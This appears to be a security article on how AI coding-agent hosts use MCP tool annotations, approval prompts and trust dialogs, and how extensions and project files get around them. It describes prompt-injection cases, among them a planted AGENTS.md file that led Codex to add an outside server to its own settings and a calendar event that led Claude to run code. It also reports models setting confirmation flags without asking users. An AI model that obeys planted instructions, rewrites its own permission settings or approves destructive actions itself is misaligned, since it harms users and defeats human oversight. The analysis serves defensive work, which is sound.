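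Hosts can build these safeguards because `rm` means the same thing on every machine, whereas a server's author can give a deletion tool any name, such as `delete_file` or `cleanup`. To get similar protection against an extension, a user has to find its destructive tools and write a rule naming each one.

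## How does a host know whether a third-party tool changes anything?

An MCP server can attach annotations to a tool, and four of them describe what the tool does. A host that reads these annotations could ask the user before a deletion and let a search run without asking, whatever the tools are named. But the host cannot check the annotations against the server's code.

### Four hints and their defaults

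According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), annotations entered the standard in its 26 March 2025 revision, through a proposal by Basil Hosmer. They consist of four true-or-false hints and an optional display title. If a server leaves out a hint, the standard supplies a default. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol's blog, gives an example of what a host might do with each hint.

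| Hint | Meaning if true | Default if missing | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additive | True | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
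| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

If a server supplies no annotations, the host should take the cautious default and assume that the tool makes changes, that these may be destructive, that repeating a call isn't safe and that the tool reaches outside systems. These defaults protect users only if the host applies them, and according to the Model Context Protocol post, hosts vary in how strictly they do.

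Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that `destructiveHint` doesn't apply when `readOnlyHint` is true, since a tool that changes nothing can't make destructive changes.

Honest developers can also disagree about what "destructive" means. The standard contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. A tool that sends an email deletes nothing, so its developer could reasonably mark it as non-destructive, even though nobody can take the email back. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how servers and hosts handle dangerous tools, counts sending messages and moving money as destructive. Developers can also interpret "open world" differently. A company might treat only systems beyond its own network as external, while someone with a local server might include everything beyond their own machine.

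An annotation describes a tool as a whole, not a particular call. The database tool `query` accepts both sales lookups and commands that erase data, so its correct label is destructive. A host that follows this label asks the user about every lookup.

### The dispute over untrusted hints

Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the Model Context Protocol post, this rule came out of a disagreement during the original review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought annotations would be very useful if hosts could trust them, but wondered how a host would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer wanted hosts to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, but especially those that describe what a tool does.

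The reviewers compromised. Under the standard, every annotation is a hint that hosts distrust by default, and each host decides how much weight to give the hints based on what it knows about the server. The schema published with the standard is closer to Hosmer's position, because it tells hosts never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

A false read-only label can do more harm than a false destructive one. If a server wrongly marks a tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, so a host can act on that label regardless of who wrote it. But the user may lose files if the host skips a prompt because a destructive tool was marked read-only. A host that asks about everything by default can use annotations to reduce prompts only if it trusts this riskier label.

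Whether a host should believe a tool's label depends on who runs the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to rely on their labels, but someone who installs a stranger's server does not. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most hosts ignore this difference and treat a server as trusted once it is installed.

### How Codex decides when to ask

Codex is a useful example because it acts on the hints and OpenAI publishes its source code. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and agent SDKs, which are toolkits for building hosts, and classed only Codex as basing its decisions on annotations. VS Code makes more limited use of them, skipping its usual prompt for tools marked read-only.

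Codex first applied its annotation test only to OpenAI's own connectors. In February 2026, OpenAI extended the test to custom servers (MCP servers that users add themselves) in a code change called *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers*. The approval prompt for these servers shows the server's name and a reason based on the annotations, such as that the tool "may modify or delete data".

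At that point, Codex asked only if `readOnlyHint` was false and either `destructiveHint` or `openWorldHint` was true. A tool marked as both read-only and destructive therefore ran without a prompt. OpenAI corrected this in *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*. After the correction, Codex asked if either of these conditions held:

- `destructiveHint` is true.
- `readOnlyHint` is false and `openWorldHint` is true.

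Both conditions in the code required a hint to be explicitly set to true or false, so a tool with no annotations met neither and ran without a prompt. The standard's defaults treat an unannotated tool as destructive, so applying them would have triggered a prompt.

Codex has since reversed its treatment of missing hints. Yao and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, found from the code that Codex now asks unless a tool's annotations fit one of two descriptions:

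- The tool is read-only and not destructive.
- The tool is non-destructive and closed-world, meaning that it doesn't reach external systems.

A tool without annotations fits neither description, so in `auto` mode Codex prompts the user. Codex uses `auto` for custom servers unless the user has set another mode for the tool or its server. Matthew Zeng introduced this default in April 2026, according to the history of Codex's *Configuration* file.

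In `writes`, the stricter mode of July 2026, a tool can run without a prompt only if it is labeled read-only. Vaughan notes that a tool with that label still triggers a prompt if it is also marked as destructive.

The table applies these rules to five tools. The column for early 2026 shows the rule after OpenAI's correction.

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | Codex, early 2026 | `auto`, November 2026 | `writes` |
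|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool marked read-only | True | False | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Delete tool marked destructive | False | True | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Tool with contradictory labels | True | True | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Tool with no annotations | Missing | Missing | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Delete tool falsely marked read-only | True | False | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Codex treats the falsely labelled delete tool the same as the search tool because their annotations are identical. Its only requirement for trusting the server is that the user added it.

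The two current modes differ on tools that make milder changes. Suppose a tool adds notes to a local notebook, and its server marks it as non-destructive and closed-world. Codex runs it without asking in `auto` but asks for approval in `writes`. Vaughan adds that Codex offers no option to remember an approval in `writes`, so the user has to confirm each change.

OpenAI's guide to approvals doesn't cover tools without annotations. According to Vaughan's July comparison of the modes, these tools run without a prompt in `auto`. This contradicts the November study, which is more recent and is based on a direct reading of the code, so the study is the better guide to what Codex does now.

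### The argument over unannotated custom servers

A host that asks for approval before using any unannotated tool will ask about many harmless searches, because many server developers never annotated their tools. In 2026 this led to an argument over custom servers, though OpenAI's own connectors did not have the problem. Pull request 16632 would have made Codex skip approval for unannotated tools on custom servers, but it closed without being merged.

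The proposal makes sense only if Codex was already asking about these tools. GitHub numbers pull requests in order, so the proposal (16632) came before Zeng's change (17843), which dates from 16 April 2026. OpenAI had therefore probably reversed the rule by mid-April, within about two months of extending the test to custom servers. If so, Vaughan's July comparison describes a rule that OpenAI had already replaced.

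Prompts cause the most trouble when nobody can answer them. In *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls under read-only/workspace-write sandbox*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Codex cancelled MCP calls in non-interactive runs, including a search of OpenAI's own developer documentation. The error message attributed the cancellations to the user. The post doesn't establish whether the tools had annotations, but missing approval is a plausible cause. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex non-interactively with a test server's delete tool, it refused the calls because nobody could approve them.

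Skipping approval would have let harmless unannotated tools run in such sessions, but also unannotated delete tools, since Codex cannot tell the two apart. Users can already solve the problem more narrowly by approving individual tools in advance. An example in OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* makes Codex ask before using a plugin's MCP server but approves the server's search tool. The user makes an exception for one tool they have reason to think is harmless, and Codex still asks before using other unannotated tools.

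### Does honest labelling pay?

Developers usually want their tools to run without interruptions, so a host's rules affect how they label tools. Under Codex's early 2026 rule, annotations could add prompts but never remove them. A search tool ran without a prompt whether or not its developer marked it as read-only. The cautious defaults for missing annotations failed in that version. A developer who followed the standard and honestly marked a delete tool as destructive therefore exposed users to prompts that leaving out the annotations would have avoided.

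The current rule removes that disadvantage. Codex prompts the user before running a delete tool if the developer marks it as destructive or leaves out the annotations, so labeling the tool honestly adds no prompts. Labeling a search tool honestly, as read-only, removes a prompt. But a developer can still avoid prompts for a delete tool by falsely marking it as read-only, and stricter defaults can't prevent this because they apply only when hints are missing.

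Since version 0.134.0, released on 26 May 2026, Codex has also run tools labelled read-only concurrently, according to MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Codex*. The label can keep a call from reaching Codex's automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles MCP calls that need approval because of their annotations or the configured mode. In the `auto` and `writes` modes, a delete tool falsely labelled read-only needs no approval, so neither a person nor the reviewer checks the call.

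A tool without annotations may still get past one of Codex's controls. The setting that blocks a connector's destructive tools relies on their annotations, and Vaughan describes a similar setting for tools labeled as having open-world access. If Codex applies these settings only to explicit labels, an unannotated delete tool would trigger an approval prompt instead of being blocked.

Outside Codex, developers have little reason to add annotations. Yao and colleagues found that 32 of the 41 hosts and SDKs have no approval step by default, while another seven, including VS Code, ask before ordinary MCP calls. Marking a tool as destructive did not change whether any of these 39 asked for approval. The researchers separately assessed one other host, which uses a classifier.

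The same study tested what happens when a host ignores the label. The researchers connected four SDKs to a server whose delete tool had an annotation but no other safeguard, then told the agent to list some notes and delete one. The list contained a prompt injection with an instruction to delete a second note. Four of the five low-cost models tested attempted the second deletion in at least some runs, and all 180 attempts succeeded.

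Yao and colleagues also estimated what would change if every host asked the user to approve any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 open-source applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Under the stricter rule, this share would fall to 5.4%, but users would see many more prompts about harmless tools. Among tools that a program used by the researchers had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

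Such an increase could worsen approval fatigue, but the estimate assumes that developers won't change their annotations. If most hosts began to show prompts for a harmless tool, its developer would have a good reason to label it.

The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which a destructive tool is labeled as safe and the server doesn't ask for confirmation either. Including tools that the program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts and SDKs. Wrong labels are therefore a practical problem, although these figures don't show that developers meant to deceive anyone. Some may have used the standard's narrower meaning of "destructive", and the AI models that classified the tools counted some reversible actions as destructive.

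### How many tools have annotations

Estimates of how many tools have annotations vary widely, partly because researchers sampled different kinds of servers. Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from all the remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and received 98,291 tool definitions from 4,838 servers. Of these definitions, 74.0% had at least one hint. But a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with any hint falls to 52.8%.

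In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random from the registry's listings on npm, a package service for JavaScript, and started 195 of them without repairs or credentials. Of those servers' 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked sample of reference and popular servers, so studies of well-known servers are likely to overstate how common annotations are.

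A third count, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools.

| Study | Tools counted | Share with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 98,291 on remote servers | 74.0%, or 52.8% without the largest publisher |
| Afsar | 2,766 on randomly drawn local servers | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

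Developers seem to decide about annotations for a whole server at once. Of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. A Codex user who adds a server without annotations will by default get a prompt for each of its tools, including search tools.

Even when annotations are present, a host may learn little from them about risk. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 3.1% of tools were explicitly marked as destructive. The most common combination of hints, which covered 39.9% of tools, came largely from the dominant publisher's template. However, 76.7% of the servers that offered several tools and set at least one hint used more than one combination, which suggests that many developers distinguish between their tools.

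Coverage appears to be poor for destructive tools, where it matters most. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of these tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own, though the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 43% to 88%).

Hosts also give users few ways to act on annotations directly. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol post reported that no host let users filter tools by annotation. The closest equivalent in a released product was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. That is a substantial minority for an optional setting, but it doesn't show whether the other users rejected the mode or didn't know about it.

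The post attributes the uneven use of annotations partly to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see approval prompts as an obstacle and prefer to rely on sandboxing. Companies want more detailed annotations than the standard offers.

### Servers that ask the user themselves

A server's developer knows what its tools do and can build in a confirmation step. MCP supports this through elicitation, in which the server sends a question for the host to show the user, but the host has to support the feature. When OpenAI extended Codex's annotation test to custom servers, it also limited elicitation to its own connectors (*Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers*). But by November, Yao and colleagues listed Codex among the hosts that show these questions by default.

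Few servers use elicitation, and most of those that do allow actions to proceed without it. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't show the question, 38 of them refuse to act, 30 go ahead anyway, and the other 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself. Such a flag is weak protection, because in 135 of 160 runs on a test server that required one, a model set it on its first call, before the server had requested it and without asking the user.

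Some developers deliberately leave confirmation to the host. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many hosts don't. Better support for elicitation wouldn't help much at present. If all 25 applications in the study displayed confirmation requests from tools, the share of pairs without enforced approval would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because most destructive tools don't send such requests.

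### Proposals for new annotations

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol post listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. The two most advanced were drafts. GitHub and OpenAI proposed one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in production. The other was a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces.

The protocol's contributors set up an interest group to consider the proposals together. In April, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed four draft proposals: the two from March, one for checks before a call, and one for model preferences. The group can make recommendations, but changes to the standard have to go through a separate process. In September, Trofimov and Novikov still described only the original four hints.

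The group is considering whether annotations should be able to change from call to call. The server could then mark a sales lookup through the `query` tool as read-only and an erase command as destructive. The group is also considering annotations on a tool's results, which could alert the host to untrusted content.

The Model Context Protocol post suggests several questions for judging proposed annotations. The first is what a host would do differently because of the annotation. Jonathan Hefner, one of the protocol's maintainers, raised this question about an early version of the governance proposal. Another is whether the standard needs the annotation. An organisation that runs both the host and the server can put its own labels in the `_meta` field, although other hosts will ignore labels they don't recognise.

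Another test in the post is whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. According to the post, if an annotation is useful only when true, the guarantee belongs in a mechanism that can enforce it, such as the authorization system or the software that runs the tool. The existing `readOnlyHint` does poorly on this test when a host uses it to skip a prompt.

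## Can an extension set its own permissions?

A false annotation lets a tool avoid user approval only if the host acts on it. Some hosts have given suppliers more direct control by letting an extension decide whether an approval prompt appears, or by accepting approvals included in a downloaded skill, plugin or project.

### When the extension decides whether to ask

If a tool's supplier decides whether an approval prompt appears, a malicious supplier will leave it out. An honest supplier may also leave it out, because prompts interrupt people and the supplier is sure the tool is harmless. But the supplier can't know what will influence the agent later, and a prompt injection can lead the agent to call an honest supplier's tool with harmful inputs. Without an approval prompt, nobody has a chance to refuse that call.

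*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2025), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, examined eight coding agents and found this error in one. That agent showed a confirmation dialog for an extension's tool only if the extension supplied one. The researchers withheld the agents' names, but the settings and programming interface they describe for this agent are VS Code's, which suggests it is GitHub Copilot.

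They also checked the ten most-installed VS Code extensions that offered tools to agents. Seven ran their tools without asking the user. These were three of the six extensions from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub and all four from other publishers.

One of the seven was Microsoft's own Web Search extension. It let the agent search the web without approval, although the host's built-in fetch tool, which did similar work, always required approval before retrieving anything. The study doesn't report what each of the other tools did, so its count shows how often developers left out the approval prompt but gives little indication of how many of the extensions were risky.

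The researchers' list of 15 issues reported to vendors does not include this finding. They left out issues that vendors considered intended behaviour, which may be why.

A host can safely let suppliers influence permission prompts if suppliers can only add prompts. Eclipse Theia, a framework for building code editors, works this way. *Theia API Documentation v1.68.0* describes a flag that developers can set on tools with broad access to the system. Theia asks the user before running a flagged tool, even if the user's general setting is to allow everything. If the user tries to turn off the prompts for that tool, Theia shows a further warning, which the developer can write. If a developer sets the flag on a tool that doesn't need it, the user has to make a few extra clicks.

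### What VS Code does now

Microsoft's guide for extension developers states that VS Code always shows a generic confirmation dialog for tools from extensions, and that the extension can customise only the message. This division is sensible because the developer can best explain the tool, while the host decides whether to ask. However, the guide already contained the same sentence about the dialog in June 2025, before the KAIST study reported tools running without one, so it shows what Microsoft intended but isn't evidence that the problem was fixed.

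Microsoft's newer documentation also leaves approval to the host. An MCP App is an interactive panel supplied by a server. According to Microsoft's *Chat participants (deprecated)*, a confirmation step inside an MCP App does not replace the host's own approval. Users can also mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. Microsoft says VS Code then always requires manual approval and stops offering to remember the answer.

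Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that even if an organisation marks a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, a Copilot session may still run it without a person confirming each call.

According to its documentation, VS Code no longer lets an extension exempt its own tools from the usual prompt, but an MCP server can still avoid the prompt by labelling a tool read-only. Repeating the KAIST test on a current version would provide better evidence, because its earlier results contradicted the documentation.

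### Skills that approve tools

A skill is a text file that can list tools the agent may use without asking. The Agent Skills standard, published by Anthropic, has an optional `allowed-tools` field for tools that are "pre-approved to run". The standard's example lists git commands, a data-processing program and the file reader. The field is experimental, and support varies between hosts.

Even Anthropic's own products treat the field differently. According to Anthropic, the field works in Claude Code in the terminal but has no effect in the company's toolkit for building custom agents, where developers have to approve tools in their application's own settings. The same skill can therefore run a command without a prompt in Claude Code but need approval for it in a custom agent.

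The list in a project's skill takes effect only after the user accepts Claude Code's workspace trust dialog, according to Claude with Skills, an independent online course. Anthropic also requires the user to accept the dialog before a project's skill folder can load as a plugin that contains hooks and MCP servers.

These lists can allow much more than the skill needs. One example in the course is recommended for skills that inspect a project's history, check its status or save changes, but it approves every git command, including `git push`, which publishes code. A user's deny rules should still block that command, though a user without such a rule relies on the skill's author to keep the list narrow.

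### Servers, hooks and settings in a project

Developers routinely copy projects from the internet, and a project can contain settings for the host that opens it. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Adversa AI of four terminal agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and the terminal version of Cursor. Once the user accepts a single trust dialog, all four start the MCP servers that the project declares. The servers start before the model requests anything, so the permission policy has no tool call to check.

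The dialogs differ in how much they reveal, but all four preselect the answer that trusts the project. Gemini CLI names the MCP servers, Cursor mentions MCP in general terms, and Copilot CLI doesn't mention it. Claude Code asks whether the user created or trusts the project. An earlier version of its dialog warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off, but Anthropic removed that choice.

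In Adversa's demonstration, the project's settings also approved the server in advance. A separate prompt about the server would then give no protection, because whoever supplied the server has already approved it in the settings.

Automated runs of Claude Code show neither the trust dialog nor the prompt about the server, so an outsider may be able to start a server without anyone's consent. If a project uses Anthropic's official GitHub Action to check pull requests, an outsider can open a pull request that declares a new server, and that server starts with access to any credentials on the machine running the check.

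Claude Code has also had flaws that let project files take effect before the user had agreed to anything. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish trade-press report, describes two found by Check Point Research. A project setting could run a command as soon as Claude Code opened the project, and a second file could start an MCP server without a warning. Both flaws have since been fixed, but Check Point regards automatic trust in project files as a wider problem among coding agents.

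Codex checks hooks more strictly than local servers. A project can declare local servers in its own Codex settings file, and Datadog Security Labs found that these start as soon as the project opens. Hooks that run commands must pass a second trust review before they run. This difference is hard to justify, because a local server is also a program that Codex starts on the developer's machine.

The table shows what each host requires before it accepts permissions or code from a project.

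| What the project contains | Host | What the user must accept first |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with a list of approved tools | Claude Code in the terminal | Workspace trust |
| Skill with a list of approved tools | Anthropic's toolkit for custom agents | Not applicable, since the toolkit ignores the list |
| Skill folder that loads as a plugin | Claude Code | Workspace trust |
| MCP server | VS Code | Workspace trust |
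| MCP server | Claude Code | Workspace trust and a prompt about the server, which project settings may answer; nothing in automated runs |
| MCP server | Gemini CLI, Cursor and Copilot CLI | Trust in the folder |
| Local MCP server | Codex | Trust in the project |
| Hook that runs a command | Codex | Trust in the project and a second review |

Most of these decisions depend on whether the user trusts the folder. Microsoft therefore advises users to open an unfamiliar project in restricted mode and read any tasks, hooks and server commands before trusting the project. This advice is sound for users who can understand those files, but many will have opened the project to get the agent's help in understanding it.

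### No rights before trust

Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, published in November 2026, addresses this problem with a rule that developers can test. Nothing in a folder may run or grant permissions until the user trusts that folder. The rule covers skills, hooks, MCP servers and settings imported from other hosts.

Joshi compares three designs. A host can accept every grant it finds, which is simple but lets any project give itself permissions. It can ignore other hosts' settings, but then it loses their deny rules. Joshi prefers the third design, in which the host accepts grants only from the user's own folders, its built-in material and installed plugins, and only while someone is present to answer prompts. A project's hooks and servers stay off until the user trusts the folder. The host then ties that trust to the exact command the user approved, or to a digital fingerprint of the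 file.

Joshi's preferred design is stricter than Claude Code for project skills, because the user still has to approve each tool. In Claude Code, trusting a project activates the approvals in its skills.

The accompanying tests try to obtain permissions improperly and check that the host refuses them:

- **Skills:** The tester puts grants in folders with misleadingly similar names, in folders reached through links, and in sessions with nobody present.
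- **Hooks:** The tester changes a hook, then changes only the script it runs, and finally withdraws trust.
- **Servers:** The tester replaces the command that the user approved.
- **Imported settings:** The tester adds rules written for another host and checks that only the restrictive ones take effect.

Joshi acknowledges that teams that share skills through a project will see more prompts, and that users may have to re-enter settings from another host. The rule can also leave a hook approved after its script changes, because the fingerprint covers the file that declares the hook but not the script it runs.

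The evidence comes from one host, Joshi's own program Crewroom. Crewroom passes its tests for most of the rule, but Joshi has only reasoned, not fully tested, that grants stop counting when nobody is present. The tests used scripted replies instead of a real model. This matters less than it would for a claim about model behaviour, because the host must enforce the rule whatever the model requests. The tests show that a developer can build such a host, but not how well other hosts meet the rule or how users would react to the extra prompts.

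The rule also depends on users thinking before they trust a project. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined findings about their products because the user had already trusted the project. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, which reported the findings, replied that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". A wary user can still decline to open a stranger's project, so Weizman goes too far in concluding that the prompt provides no protection. But acceptance is weak evidence that the user meant to approve every server and hook inside.

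### An instruction file that changed Codex's settings

A trusted folder can also widen permissions through text the model reads, even if the folder declares no server or hook. Forever Security's report *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a case on 22 October 2026. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Forever Security had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package and traced the instruction to an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder. Developers normally use these text files to give coding agents guidance about a project. Websites can save files to Downloads without the user's approval, and nobody knew how this one had got there.

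The researchers reproduced the attack on an isolated machine. When they started Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it a task, Codex first registered an outside server in the user's own settings and then installed the package. These settings apply to every project, so later Codex sessions loaded the server wherever the user was working.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the package. The rate may not apply to every configuration, because the article doesn't give Codex's approval and sandbox settings, and the default sandbox should stop shell commands from writing outside the workspace.

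Claude Code was harder to mislead. In about half the attempts with a different file, which the researchers wrote, it changed a setting so that its traffic went to their server. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this.

Codex follows an instruction file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in that folder. Users may also not know that it contains an instruction file. All eight agents in the KAIST study read instruction files from the project, and seven did so without notifying the user.

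Forever advises users not to start agents in Downloads, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to check the host's settings for unfamiliar servers. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as intended. That may be true of the model, but the host can still stop the model from editing the settings that govern it.

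Joshi's separate rule for this requires the host to save standing approvals only in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. To pass the test, a host must block every attempt to change that file, both with its file tools and from a sandboxed shell. Crewroom passed, including in its real sandbox. The rule covers saved approvals, but a host could protect its list of servers in the same way. Codex would then have needed the user to add the server, regardless of the instructions in the planted file.

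## What can an extension do with the user's own privileges?

Codex's list of servers needs protection because each local server on it is a program that the host will start on the user's machine. The permission policy governs the tools this program offers, but not what else the program does.

### What a local server inherits

A local MCP server runs as an ordinary process under the user's account, so it can normally open any file the user can open, including private documents, browser data and the key files used to log in to other computers. It can also use the network and start other programs. It normally can't read files in another person's account or change protected system settings without an administrator's approval.

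The process also receives environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. A host can withhold some of these variables, but a server that works with an outside account needs a credential for it, and that credential lets the server act beyond the user's machine. The NSA gives GitHub's MCP server as an example. Users grant it blanket access, which can include reading and writing to all their repositories, public and private. Malicious or compromised tools could therefore copy private material into a public repository without the user noticing.

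A server also runs for much longer than any one tool call. Under the Model Context Protocol, the host should restart a local server that exits unexpectedly. To shut one down, the host closes the server's input, waits for it to exit and ends the process by force if it doesn't. The server is idle between calls only if its author wrote it that way, and any program it has started may keep running after the server exits. Terminal agents have a similar problem with background tasks. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that a host can report a task as stopped while its process keeps running.

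### A server that only looks up the weather

Suppose a user installs a local server whose only declared tool is `get_weather`. The tool takes a city and returns a forecast, and its read-only annotation is accurate.

The host has to start the server process before it can request the list of tools. By the time the user sees a tool name such as `get_weather`, the server's code is already running and could have read a key file and sent it to a third party. If the user denies the tool, the model can't call it, but the process keeps running.

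| What the weather server does | What the host sees | Can the user prevent it by refusing a tool call? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its code at startup | That a process has started | No |
| Looks up the forecast for Oslo | The city and the forecast | Yes |
| Also passes the city to an advertiser during the lookup | The city and the forecast | Yes, but the prompt gives no reason to refuse |
| Reads a key file in the user's home folder | Nothing | No |
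| Sends the key to an outside address | Nothing | No |

The built-in shell gets more scrutiny for the same actions. If the model used the shell to read the key and send it away, Claude Code would check the command against its rules, and Codex's default sandbox would block the network connection. The weather server opens the file directly, without making such a request, as any program can unless something confines it.

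Even among a host's own tools, a check on one may not cover another that can do the same thing. Li and colleagues found that a file write refused by the file tool could still go through the shell, because the checks apply to individual tools rather than to the whole process. They conclude that approval prompts limit an agent's authority only at the point where it calls a tool. The prompts therefore don't cover actions that a local server takes on its own.

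A remote weather server runs on the operator's computers, so it can't read the user's key file as a local server running with the user's privileges could. The approval prompt for `get_weather` may look the same for both servers.

A local server can do harm if its author included malicious code or accidentally left a flaw that an outsider can exploit. It can also do harm when its code works as intended, if a prompt injection leads the model to call it with harmful inputs. Approval prompts are most useful against this last kind of misuse, because the harmful request passes through the host, where a person can see it.

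### Malicious code: the copied Postmark server

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, `postmark-mcp`, let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September. It added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package's developer. The copies could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

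The developer had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm. Postmark said it was not affiliated with the package, Paubox reported. The earlier versions had worked properly, so a user who tested one of them would have found nothing wrong.

Approval prompts would not have exposed the theft. A host could show the recipient and text that the model supplied, but the server added the hidden recipient after the host forwarded the call. The server also used far less than its local privileges allowed. It did not need to search the user's files or contact an unfamiliar website, because Postmark's own service delivered the copies.

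The scale is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 20% were in active use, which gives 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, 3,000 to 15,000 emails would have leaked daily. ThaiCERT puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, so most of them must have come within a short period. Some may have come from automated systems. Koi sells protection against such packages, and its estimate is better read as a rough upper range than as a count of victims.

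When Koi contacted the developer, the developer deleted the package from npm without explanation. That stopped new downloads but left installed copies running. Affected users had to uninstall the server themselves and change any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

Attackers could easily get other malicious servers listed in MCP registries. OX Security, another security company, reports in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that it submitted a test entry to 11 registries and nine accepted it. The company recommends installing servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's registry.

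### Honest code with a flaw

A flaw in an honest server can give an outsider the server's privileges. One example is `kubectl-mcp-server`, which lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports that a malicious web page could run code on the computer of a user who interacted with the page. The server had about 10,000 downloads on Docker Hub, a service that distributes packaged software. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-65719 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

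An attack from a web page may not involve the model, so the host may have no tool call to show the user. Local servers that accept web requests are particularly exposed because the user's browser runs on the same machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that developers of local servers use stdio, which limits access to the client that started the server. For servers that need web requests, it recommends requiring a token or restricting access in some other way.

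OX Security also reported that the document converter MarkItDown, with 50,000 Docker Hub downloads, could expose any file on the user's machine. According to the NSA, MCP Inspector, which developers use to test servers, had a flaw that let attackers run code remotely until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

The clearest dated, large-scale case involves websites rather than personal computers. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists a flaw in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, that let people gain greater privileges through MCP. It affected more than 100,000 sites, and a patch came out on 18 June 2025. The figure probably counts all sites that had the plugin, whether or not anyone attacked them.

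When a server runs remotely instead of on the user's machine, one mistake by its operator can affect many customers at once. In May 2025, a fault in the MCP service of Asana, a project-management company, let data cross between customer organisations. The fault did not put customers' laptops at risk, but the Coalition for Secure AI says it affected up to 1,000 enterprises.

The remedies also differ. When an honest server has a flaw, users can fix it by installing a patch. Updating `postmark-mcp` was not a reliable fix, because the next version came from the same person who had added the malicious code to the last one.

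### Honest code misused by the model: the LayerX dispute

Some servers are dangerous even when they work as intended. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, developers sometimes build overly powerful tools, assuming the model will call them correctly. In one demonstration, text in a support ticket could lead an agent such as Cursor to expose private tables from a database hosted by Supabase. The server had direct access to the database and did what the agent requested.

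On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX, since bought by Akamai, described a case involving Claude Desktop Extensions. These are local MCP servers that users of Anthropic's desktop app can install with one click. LayerX researcher Paz asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to run code. Claude passed them to Desktop Commander, an extension that executes commands, and the code ran on the user's machine without an approval prompt.

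LayerX said the problem affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users, and rated its severity 10 out of 10. These figures describe exposure, and they are based on a demonstration, not an attack on real users. The demonstration also required an extension that can execute commands. A user who had connected only a calendar and a weather server would not have given Claude the same means of running code.

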